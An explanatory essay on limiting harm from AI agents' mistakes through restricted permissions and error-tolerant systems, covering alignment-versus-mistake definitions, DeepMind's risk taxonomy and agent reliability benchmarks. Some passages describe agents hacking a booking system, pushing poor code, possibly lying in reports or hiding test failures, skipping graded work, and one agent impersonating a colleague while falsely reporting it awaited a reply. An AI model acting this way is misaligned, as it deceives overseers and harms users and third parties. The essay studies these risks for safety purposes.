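# Action restriction and error tolerance as safety measures for capable AI agents

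## What are action restriction and error tolerance?

Action restriction and error tolerance are two ways of limiting the harm that an AI agent does when it makes a mistake. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or changing records. Action restriction means limiting what the agent can do, how much it may do, how fast, and with whose approval. Error tolerance is a property of the whole system around the agent, including the people and other software in it. A system is error-tolerant if it stays acceptably safe when some of its parts, including the agent, get something wrong. Both ideas are much older than AI. The daily limit on a cash card is an action restriction, and a spare tyre is a simple form of error tolerance.

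A mistake in this sense is an action that causes harm the agent neither intended nor foresaw. An agent trying to do exactly what its user wants can still make one, just as a devoted assistant can send a letter to the wrong address.

Such mistakes matter more now because people trust agents with more. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier (Zorz, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026). The consumer-goods company Unilever uses five agents to read, check and enter orders that arrive by email or on paper (PYMNTS, *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents*, 2026). Consumers are also giving agents access to their inboxes, browsers and payment accounts, and some of these agents can cancel a subscription on their own (PYMNTS, *Consumer AI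 Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice*, 2026).

### How an agent works

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to produce more of it. The model itself only takes in and produces text. A second, fairly ordinary program, called the harness, surrounds the model and turns some of its output into actions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the details of what to do with it, such as a command to run. If the model requests a call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends the longer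 text back. The model reads the result and chooses again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no further request.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives a short example. A user asks the agent to fix failing tests in a program's login code. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the code and the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again and sees them pass. Then it writes one sentence to the user. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds within a single request.

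Unless someone has set the harness to ask for approval, an agent can work from the request to its closing message without anyone checking what it does. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent worked for a median of around 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. An agent that misreads something early in such a long stretch can spend the rest of it building on the error.

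The model never acts on the outside world directly. It outputs a request, which the harness executes. A limit placed between the request and its execution therefore works regardless of what the model has concluded.

### Tools and permissions

petermccannstrain's essay *Tools Give Models Hands* compares a model that can only write about deleting a database to one that has the tools to delete it. The model may be the same in both cases, but the action space, the set of actions an agent can take in a given deployment, is different.

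An agent's tools define its action space, and permissions narrow it. The harness enforces some of these permissions. With Anthropic's software, a developer can approve certain tools in advance, block others, and require a person's consent for the rest. The developer can also allow only one kind of command. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

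Other permissions are set in the system that the agent calls. A database or mail server requires a credential, such as a password or secret key, and grants whatever rights go with it. The server can't check requests against the task the user gave the agent, so it will carry out a request to delete everything if the credential allows it.

A model whose only tools read and search files can do nothing worse to those files than describe them wrongly. With a command line, the same model can do nearly anything that the computer account it runs under can do, and it can use any credential in a file it can reach. An agent's action space can also be wider than its owner thinks. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits which files and networks a program can reach) covers only the built-in command tool. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own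 limits.

Six cyber security agencies from five countries take the same view in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Their examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

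Practice lags behind that advice. Most respondents in the survey that Zorz describes agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter picked an explicit definition of what an agent is permitted to do, which ranked last. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that the obstacle is friction: it is hard to work out in advance what a new agent needs, nobody wants to break the workflow that made it useful, and organizations rarely get around to tightening its permissions.

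### The old test environment

An invented example shows how such loose access can cause harm. A small company runs an online shop. Its developers try out changes in test environments, which are copies of the shop with made-up customers. The real orders are in the live database. One developer asks a coding agent to delete an old test environment that nobody uses. The agent is trying to do what she wants. It uses a credential from the project's settings file, and that credential also gives access to the live database, because a colleague found it convenient to have one credential for both.

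The agent lists the databases and finds two, whose names don't show which is live and which is for testing. The live database is the older one. The agent takes "old" to mean that one, requests its deletion, receives a message that the deletion succeeded, and tells the developer that the old test environment is gone.

A careful person would probably have stopped to ask. But a person would also have sensed the difference between a test system and a live one, which, as petermccannstrain points out, software interfaces rarely show. When one credential gives access to both systems, only their names separate them. In a similar real case in February 2026, a coding agent deleted the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for data engineers.

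The company could have made this safer by improving the agent. With a better model or better instructions, the agent might check which database the live shop is using before it deletes anything. That would improve its reliability, meaning how dependably it achieves what it is trying to do. The mistake would become rarer, but when it did happen, the company would lose just as much as before.

Removing the agent's access to the live database, by contrast, is action restriction. The developer issues a new credential that works only for the test environment. The agent may still misread "old" and request the same deletion, but the database server rejects the request and returns an error. This works even if nobody foresees how the agent will go wrong. However, somebody must create and maintain the narrower credential, and the agent can no longer help with jobs that need the live database. The restriction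 also protects only what the agent can't access. If the new credential opens several test environments, the agent can still delete one that a colleague is using.

A separate backup adds error tolerance to the system around the agent and leaves the agent and its access unchanged. Every night, the company copies the live database to a place that the agent's credential can't reach. The agent's deletion still takes the shop down, but staff restore last night's copy and reopen some hours later without that day's orders. If the agent's credential also gave access to the backup, the agent could delete that too.

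The terms overlap a little, because a narrow credential also helps the system stay safe when the agent errs and so could count as error tolerance. The useful difference is timing. A restriction prevents a harmful action, while a backup helps the company recover after one has happened. A company can use both and also improve the agent. The backup would also protect against a failed disk or a tired developer's mistake.

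Companies differ on how far they trust agents with live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already let certain low-risk changes to live systems go through without human review, and another 24% were building towards it. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in July. The August survey had only 140 respondents, who chose to take part, so the fall is weak evidence about companies in general.

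### Severity, frequency and reversibility

Severity is how much harm a mistake does when it happens. In the example, it depends almost entirely on what the agent could reach. The same misreading would make a colleague spend an afternoon rebuilding a test environment if the agent had the narrow credential, but would make the company lose its order book if the agent had the broad one.

Frequency is how often a given kind of mistake happens in a given period, and it depends on both the error rate and the amount of work. Suppose the agent does ten clean-ups a week and picks the wrong database once in a thousand clean-ups. That comes to 520 clean-ups a year and roughly one lost database every two years. A model ten times as reliable would lose one about every twenty years. But if the company then ordered a hundred clean-ups a week, it would again lose one about every two years. Real use of agents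 is growing. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

Reversibility is whether someone can undo the harmful effects with acceptable effort and expense, and within the time available. It can be partial, as when the backup restores yesterday's orders but not today's. It can also be temporary. If the shop's hosting company keeps deleted databases for seven days, someone has to notice the deletion and reverse it within that week. Some effects can't be undone at all, such as an email that a customer has already read. Even minor harm can be irreversible. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back.

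Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic classed 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible. It found that 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% seemed to have a human involved. These figures are uncertain because a Claude model classified the calls, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It also judged each call in isolation, so it could miss harm that builds up over a sequence. The data end in early 2026. The cyber security agencies want a person to approve irreversible actions beforehand, and TechInformed lists system resets and the deletion of critical records among their examples.

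For a company that wants to apply such ideas tool by tool, petermccannstrain offers a scheme that scores each tool from 0 to 3 for scope (how far a wrong call can reach), reversibility (how hard the call is to undo) and observability (how long it takes anyone outside the agent to notice it). The highest score determines how the agent may use the tool, because two good scores could offset a terrible one in an average. A single 3 rules out unattended use, a 2 means that a person must approve the call, and a tool with nothing above 1 may run freely. In the shop, deletion with the broad credential, no backup and no alarm scores 3 on all counts. Limiting the credential to one test environment lowers scope to 1, an immediate alert lowers observability to 1, and a dependable way to restore the data by hand lowers reversibility to 2. The agent could then delete the test environment once the developer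 had approved it.

The scheme treats severity as part of reversibility, on the ground that what matters is lasting harm. But an action can cause lasting harm even when its technical effects are reversed. A shop whose systems are down on the busiest day of its year loses those sales, even if every record is restored by evening. The scheme can also be too strict about harmless actions. Permanently deleting the old test environment scores a 3 and so fails the test for unattended use, even though nobody would miss it.

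## How does an alignment failure differ from a mistake?

The agent that deleted the shop's live database was trying to do what its user wanted. Another agent might send the same command because it aimed only to finish the task and did not care which database it deleted. The shop loses its orders either way, but while an agent that misread a name needs better information or judgement, one with the wrong aim needs a different aim, and making it more capable could make things worse. Researchers largely agree that this distinction matters, but they have argued for years about how to define it.

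### Trying to do what the operator wants

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition of "alignment" that concerns only motives, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect of an action (a change the task didn't call for), or notice the side effect but not realise that the operator would object. Teaching the assistant more about the world would improve their work without making them more aligned.

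This definition doesn't limit how bad an aligned AI's errors can be. One of Christiano's examples is an AI that tries to build an aligned successor but builds an unaligned one. An aligned AI can also be wrong about when to ask. It would try to weigh how much a decision matters, how sure it is and how annoying the interruption would be, and it could misjudge any of these. The shop's agent made this kind of error when it went ahead without asking which database was the old one.

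The phrase "what the operator wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* (about what is said) and *de re* (about the thing). In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. On the de dicto reading, the AI is trying to do whatever the operator wants but has a false belief about what that is. On the de re reading, "what the operator wants" means the oranges themselves, which the AI is not trying to buy. Christiano intended the de dicto reading, which makes the apple buyer aligned. The shop's agent is aligned too, since it meant to delete whichever database the developer had in mind. On the de re reading, every agent that misunderstood a request would be misaligned, and the term would no longer distinguish mistakes from wrong aims.

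Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He thought it was wrong to say that an AI is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people don't aim to have as many as possible.

### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, read the proposal as dividing the whole problem into motivation and competence. Motivation means building an AI that is trying to do what people want, and competence means making it good enough to succeed. In an older division, the first step was to define the desired behaviour exactly and the second was to find a way to make an AI produce it.

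Shah preferred the new division mainly because it isolated the most urgent problem, motivation. An AI that is trying to help could still make mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction. There is also some evidence from people that good motivation is achievable, since one person can sincerely try to help another without being able to write down the other's goals, let alone act on them perfectly. Shah also expected dividing the problem into motivation and competence to lead to milder failures. An AI that skilfully pursues a slightly wrong definition of good behaviour can produce terrible results, whereas incompetence tends to cause small problems. Shah conceded that the division was informal and that researchers had done little work within it.

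Christiano agreed that motivation was the more urgent part, but because of his numerical estimates rather than as a matter of principle. He estimated a more than one in three chance that AI would become clearly superhuman within twenty "subjective years", which measure how much thinking and change takes place rather than calendar time, since AI could speed both up. In those cases, he guessed, misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value. Taking the chance as one third, the expected loss is a little under 7% of that value, or about 0.3% per subjective year.

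### Objections to the division

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, found the division useful but objected to the ranking. The division moved problems that Dai considered crucial from "alignment" to "competence", with the suggestion that they could wait. Dai's main example was an AI that means well but damages people's values. Such an AI might give people power faster than their moral judgement can adapt. It might also invent pleasures they can't resist, or sincerely offer them moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

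Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would probably see that it should help people understand their own values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai answered that giving this help is much harder than seeing the need for it, which is easy, and that someone very unsure of their own values can't say which actions are high-impact. Attempts to make agents limit their own effects face the same difficulty.

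Dai estimated that well-meaning AI that corrupts values and badly motivated AI posed about equal risks to humanity's future, each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within twenty subjective years. Christiano thought work on the corruption of values would do perhaps a tenth as much good as work on motivation. Neither estimate was based on measurements. Their practical advice differed less than their estimates. Dai counted about twenty people working full-time on motivation and none on the corruption of values, and argued that even a risk a tenth as large deserved two people. Christiano was happy with a ten-to-one ratio and accepted that a definition shouldn't settle which research comes first.

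Dai's examples are a good reason not to assume that mistakes are minor. They also show a kind of mistake that tool permissions do little to prevent, since an agent can talk somebody into a bad idea through conversation alone.

Vanessa Kosoy, also an alignment researcher, raised a different objection, asking where being wrong about what the user wants ends and pursuing something else begins. The same worry came up in an exchange about a hypothetical AI that infers its user's wishes by a hand-written procedure. The procedure usually works, but it always misses the user's objection to one particular kind of harm. Perhaps this AI is still trying to do what the user wants, with one gap in its knowledge. But if the gaps grow larger and more numerous, at some point it becomes odd to say that the AI is trying to serve the user at all, and the definition doesn't specify where that point is.

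Christiano had no more precise definition. Nobody will build an AI that knows every relevant fact about its user's preferences, so any usable definition has to tolerate some errors, and there may be no clear boundary between success and failure. Christiano also rejected a proposal to judge an AI by how much good it would do with unlimited computing power, because such an AI could avoid errors that real systems can't help making when they model people imperfectly.

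Critics in the discussion also doubted that engineers could solve the two parts separately. If engineers produced good motivation with one method, such as training an AI to imitate a helpful person, they would then have to find a way to make that imitation more capable, and might have to solve both problems together. By contrast, under the older division, engineers could in principle put a correct statement of the goal into any system that was good at pursuing goals.

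I think Christiano's distinction holds for clear cases despite these objections, but it is blurry for cases in between. The shop's agent had one false belief about one database, and nothing suggests it was pursuing a different goal. An agent that misjudges its user's wishes a hundred times, always in ways that let it finish sooner, is much harder to classify.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

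Shah later joined Google DeepMind and became first author of the company's plan for making advanced AI safe. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the ways in which AI could cause harm into four areas. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.)

In *misuse*, a user deliberately has the AI do something harmful that its developer did not intend, such as helping to attack critical infrastructure. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a *mistake*, the AI causes harm without knowing it will. *Structural risks* arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm. The categories can overlap, and the purpose of separating them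 is to match each with suitable remedies.

In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes a power cut. Harm counts as a mistake only if it follows from a fairly short run of outputs, during which the surroundings stay roughly the same. Harm that builds up over years, while people have plenty of time to respond, counts as a structural risk, and harm that the user asked for counts as misuse.

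The distinction then depends largely on what an AI "knows", which Shah and colleagues define broadly. They call harm misalignment if it happens for an *intrinsic* reason that the designers would not endorse, meaning a reason present in the AI or its training that the AI could in principle predict. The AI need not be able to put the reason into words; it is enough that researchers could detect it in the model's internal activity. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. If an AI tells a normally funny joke about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

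DeepMind's definition may classify some cases differently from Christiano's. A lending model that rejects too many applicants from minority groups is misaligned in DeepMind's sense, because something inside the model makes its decisions depend on the applicant's group. Yet one could also describe the model as trying to pick good borrowers and doing so badly. In the shop example, the deletion was a mistake because the fact the agent lacked was outside it, in two databases whose names were uninformative. But if training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and never for stopping to ask, its habit of guessing would be an intrinsic reason for the deletion, which could then count as misalignment.

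If overseers knew everything the AI knew and always judged its outputs correctly, they could rule out misalignment but not mistakes. An AI might design a new compound with destructive properties that neither it nor anyone else had foreseen, and even the best-informed overseer would approve it. Mistakes can also come from missing context. Medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI that sees only the digital records can make a poor decision, and inspecting the AI would not reveal why.

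### Why DeepMind sets mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues define mistakes but leave them out of the rest of their plan, mainly because a mistake involves no adversary. A hacker or a misaligned AI may search for the weak point in a safeguard, whereas an agent making a mistake finds one only by chance. Existing defences against attackers should also stop most accidents. Where no such defences exist, industries rely on testing and other ordinary safety engineering, which have made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. Shah and colleagues expect the same methods to work about as well on errors by AI.

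They make two exceptions. An AI doing new scientific research could develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and military competition could push countries to use AI where a single error would be disastrous. For mistakes in general, they recommend more capable AI, since errors come from a lack of ability or information. If that doesn't give enough assurance, they suggest keeping AI out of extreme-stakes decisions, introducing it in stages as self-driving car companies do, and using "shields", which check that an action is safe before it happens. An AI that managed data centre cooling had such a shield.

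This argument is reassuring only about "severe" harm, by which the paper means large-scale harm to humanity. The paper acknowledges that this high bar partly explains why human error so seldom reaches it. A company that loses its order book has had a serious accident, but one that falls far below the bar. The argument also depends on people continuing to apply safety engineering to AI, such as keeping an agent away from high-stakes decisions and checking its actions. Both are forms of action restriction, so the case for setting mistakes aside assumes that somebody is restricting the agents. The survey of IT and security decision-makers suggests that companies often do this loosely.

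### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Shah and colleagues cite the engineer Nancy Leveson on safety engineering, but Leveson is less confident in its ordinary methods than they are. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that techniques such as installing a spare component in case one fails worked well for electromechanical machines but are ineffective against many accidents that involve software. The problem starts with the assumption that a system is safe if its parts are reliable. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, whereas safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Under these definitions, a system can have either property without the other.

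The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how reliable parts can make an unsafe system. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs on the way down, the movement produced stray signals, as expected. The software registered these signals as a landing and shut off the engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

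The shop could lose its database in the same way. Suppose the developer wrongly believes the test copy is the older database and tells the agent to delete the older one. The agent follows the instruction exactly, the harness runs the command correctly, and the server accepts a valid credential. The shop's database is deleted even though every part worked, so a more reliable agent would not have prevented the loss.

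Safe systems can also have unreliable parts. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that air traffic controllers make mistakes, but ample space between aircraft lets them correct those mistakes before anyone is in danger. This error tolerance limits traffic, because the same airspace could hold more aircraft if they flew closer together. Leveson adds that unreliability can itself prevent harm, as when operators averted accidents by ignoring procedures that turned out to be unsafe. An agent that refuses to carry out a destructive instruction without confirmation looks unreliable to an owner who counts only completed tasks.

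*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and advises designers to look for hazards in the whole system. A hazard here is a state that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. In the shop, the hazard was a clean-up credential that also opened the live database, and it existed before any agent had made an error. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that technical work on AI safety mostly improves the reliability of a model's outputs, although safety is a property of the larger system in which people use the model.

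Leveson's full method of analysis, which maps how people, organisations and machines control one another, is less certain to work for AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats this as an open question and warns that as such an analysis becomes more detailed, people may more easily take passing it as proof of safety. The basic distinction between reliability and safety doesn't depend on whether the full method works for AI.

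### Telling the cases apart

Alignment and reliability can vary separately, which gives four combinations. A "reliable" agent here is one that dependably achieves what it is trying to do, whether or not anyone else wants it. The ticket-booking case comes from *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the announcement of DeepMind's plan. The case of the agent that wants its code accepted is adapted from the plan itself.

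| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | An agent deletes exactly the database its user named. Restriction helps if the user named the wrong one. | The shop's agent misreads "old" and requests deletion of the live database. Restriction helps greatly. |
| Not aligned | An agent asked for cinema tickets hacks the booking system and gets seats that other people had already taken. Restriction helps while it holds. | An agent wants its code accepted whatever the quality, but reviewers often catch its poor work. Restriction limits what the rest can damage. |

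Action restriction can help in all four cells because it applies to a request regardless of the motive behind it. The benefit is clearest for the aligned but unreliable agent, which isn't trying to defeat the limit. But a helpful agent whose request is refused might still find a second credential and use it in good faith, so the limit has to cover that route too.

A restriction mostly hinders an aligned and reliable agent, though it helps when the instruction or the surrounding system is at fault. Misaligned agents are harder to contain. A reliable misaligned agent may search for gaps in the restriction, and any misaligned agent, reliable or not, can do harm with actions that its permissions allow. For example, an agent whose job requires submitting code can submit harmful code. DeepMind's plan still includes access controls and monitoring as a second line of defence against misaligned AI,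 which it treats as an untrusted insider.

Someone who investigates a single accident often can't tell whether it came from a mistake, an alignment failure or both. The agent could have deleted the live database because the developer named the wrong database, or because it misread the right name. It could also have wanted the task marked complete and not cared what it deleted, or tried to remove evidence of a failed test and hit the wrong target. The log would contain the same command, credential and success message in every case. The agent's closing report that the old test environment is gone could be an honest error or a lie.

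Investigators can narrow the possibilities by repeating the task under varied conditions to see whether the errors scatter (variance) or lean in one direction (bias). They can also look at what the agent had been told, and perhaps at the model's internal activity. This takes time, but the company has to decide on the day of the accident what to do about the agent's access. A credential that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion whatever the cause, provided that the agent could not obtain another.

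## Do more capable agents make fewer harmful mistakes?

Google DeepMind's plan recommends more capable AI as the first remedy for mistakes. Newer agents usually fail less often on the same job. But people also give more capable agents longer jobs, and a small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of error over the whole job.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it gets all N steps right is then 0.99^N, which drops below half at 69 steps and is about 37% at 100 steps.

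| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that errs a tenth as often can therefore take about ten times as many steps at the same risk.

This calculation underestimates how often agents that repair their errors succeed, because it counts one wrong step as a failed job. A coding agent that breaks something often sees a test fail and fixes the code. If an agent fixes nine in ten of its errors before they affect the result, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it fixes only half, the chance is 61%.

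*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected office-software jobs, such as renewing an expired access code so that a failed data transfer could run. The models passed 93% of the jobs when they did them one at a time. On 20-job chains, they succeeded 33 percentage points more often than multiplying the single-job success rates together would predict. Recovery from mistakes probably explains only part of the gap. The grader didn't check every link in a chain, and successful runs on the longest chains made a median of just 14 calls, so agents could evidently skip some of the work.

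Other agents do worse than the simple prediction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models, including Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, multiplying that rate by itself four times over predicts 33% (0.758⁴), but the model passed 22%. The proposed explanation is that an agent with a wrong idea tends to stick to it.

Agents' errors do tend to follow one another. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step but 40.4% after an incorrect one. For a given overall error rate, though, clustering alone would make flawless runs more common. At those two rates, an agent errs on about 4.8% of its steps in the long run, and more than half of 20-step runs contain no errors, compared with 37% if the errors fell at random. So when success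 falls faster with task length than you would expect from multiplying per-step success rates, the longer tasks are probably also harder at each step.

Clustering makes the bad runs worse. After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never recovered to solve the task, according to the language models that graded them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline for comparison. The survey suggests instead that runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

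Agents often fail to correct an error even when the run's record contains evidence of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In another run they describe, an agent at a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures don't measure how often agents correct their errors and succeed.

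### Accuracy and reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents become more dependable as their accuracy (the share of tasks they get right) rises. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 of GAIA's questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 simulated airline customer service tasks in τ-bench that earlier checks had found free of grading errors.

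Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost about the same.
- *Robustness* is whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

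The researchers ran every task five times. They also wrote five rewordings of each instruction, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, maintained by the same group, the least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate gets 80.0% right and scores 0.85. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

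Recent models estimate their overall success rate much better than earlier ones, but on the GAIA benchmark they are no better at identifying which of their answers are wrong, and some are worse. If an agent correctly predicts that it will fail a fifth of its tasks but can't tell which ones, it gives its user little help in deciding what to check.

### What the consistency score measures

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by taking the share of runs in which an agent passes a task, p, calculating (2p − 1)², and averaging the result over all tasks. Two agents that are both 50% accurate can therefore score differently. An agent that always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, because its p is 1 or 0 on every task. An agent that passes every task half the time scores 0, because its p is always 0.5.

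Two agents with the same accuracy can need very different precautions. If one always passes the same tasks, a company could use it for those and give the rest to someone else. It could not do this with an inconsistent agent, which might fail any task on any day. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point in response to the objection that reliability is redundant once agents are capable enough. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect.

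The formula gives an agent a high score for failing consistently. If an agent improves from never passing a task to passing it half the time, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0. The tracker shows this pattern, with outcome consistency scores of 0.80 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3%, and 0.85 for the one with 80.0%. Consistency can therefore stay flat even when the number of tasks an agent can do every time rises sharply. This scoring rule may also help explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.

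Five runs per task also give only a rough measure. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because so few runs often produce lopsided results, such as four passes and one failure. An earlier version of the metric had a worse flaw, giving a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The group corrected it after readers pointed it out, and the general trend remained.

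### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety, because an average hides the rare events that cause the worst harm. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still get an excellent average. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint on deployment.

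The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96. That single number conceals how often the model breaks rules and how serious the violations are. An airline might accept a score of 0.96 but not violations in about one of every sixteen cases, many of them more than minor.

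The trend in harmful mistakes is better than the reliability score suggests. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation. This evidence comes from a small set of airline tasks, and GPT-4o, an older language model, judged the violations.

### Results from later in 2026

Some newer models repeat their successes much more consistently than earlier ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. GPT-5.2 passed 46% of single runs and had an estimated 12% chance of passing a task 20 times in a row. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the single-run figure was about a quarter higher, at 58%, while the 20-run figure was almost four times as high, at 47%. Claude Opus 5 reached 48% on the 20-run measure. But Kimi K3 passed 94% of the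 tasks at least once and had only an 18% chance of passing one 20 times in a row, so an agent that can solve a task won't necessarily solve it reliably.

A model that can solve more tasks may solve fewer of them consistently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but someone who has to rely on one attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

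Even the best agents are still inconsistent at everyday office work. *CoworkerBench* (2026) reports that its top agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 84% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50% in all three. It solved 32 tasks in some runs and not others. On 16 of these, the agent did something in a failed run that the task required it not to do, such as making an advertiser an unapproved offer.

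Tests in clean conditions can also make agents look more reliable than they are. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents' performance on tasks with and without realistic hazards. With hazards, the success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, while that of the five weakest fell by only 24.5 percentage points. However, the strongest models started from a higher success rate, and they kept about half of it, which is close to the average for all the models. Most of the loss came from tasks that the agents could no longer solve in any attempt, so running them again would not have helped much.

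### Varying errors and consistent errors

An agent can get something wrong in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from variance.

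In the simplest case, an agent passes a single test in a share p of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, which is the sum of the bias², (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it equals p. If an agent improves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9, its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The variance is closely related to the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p).

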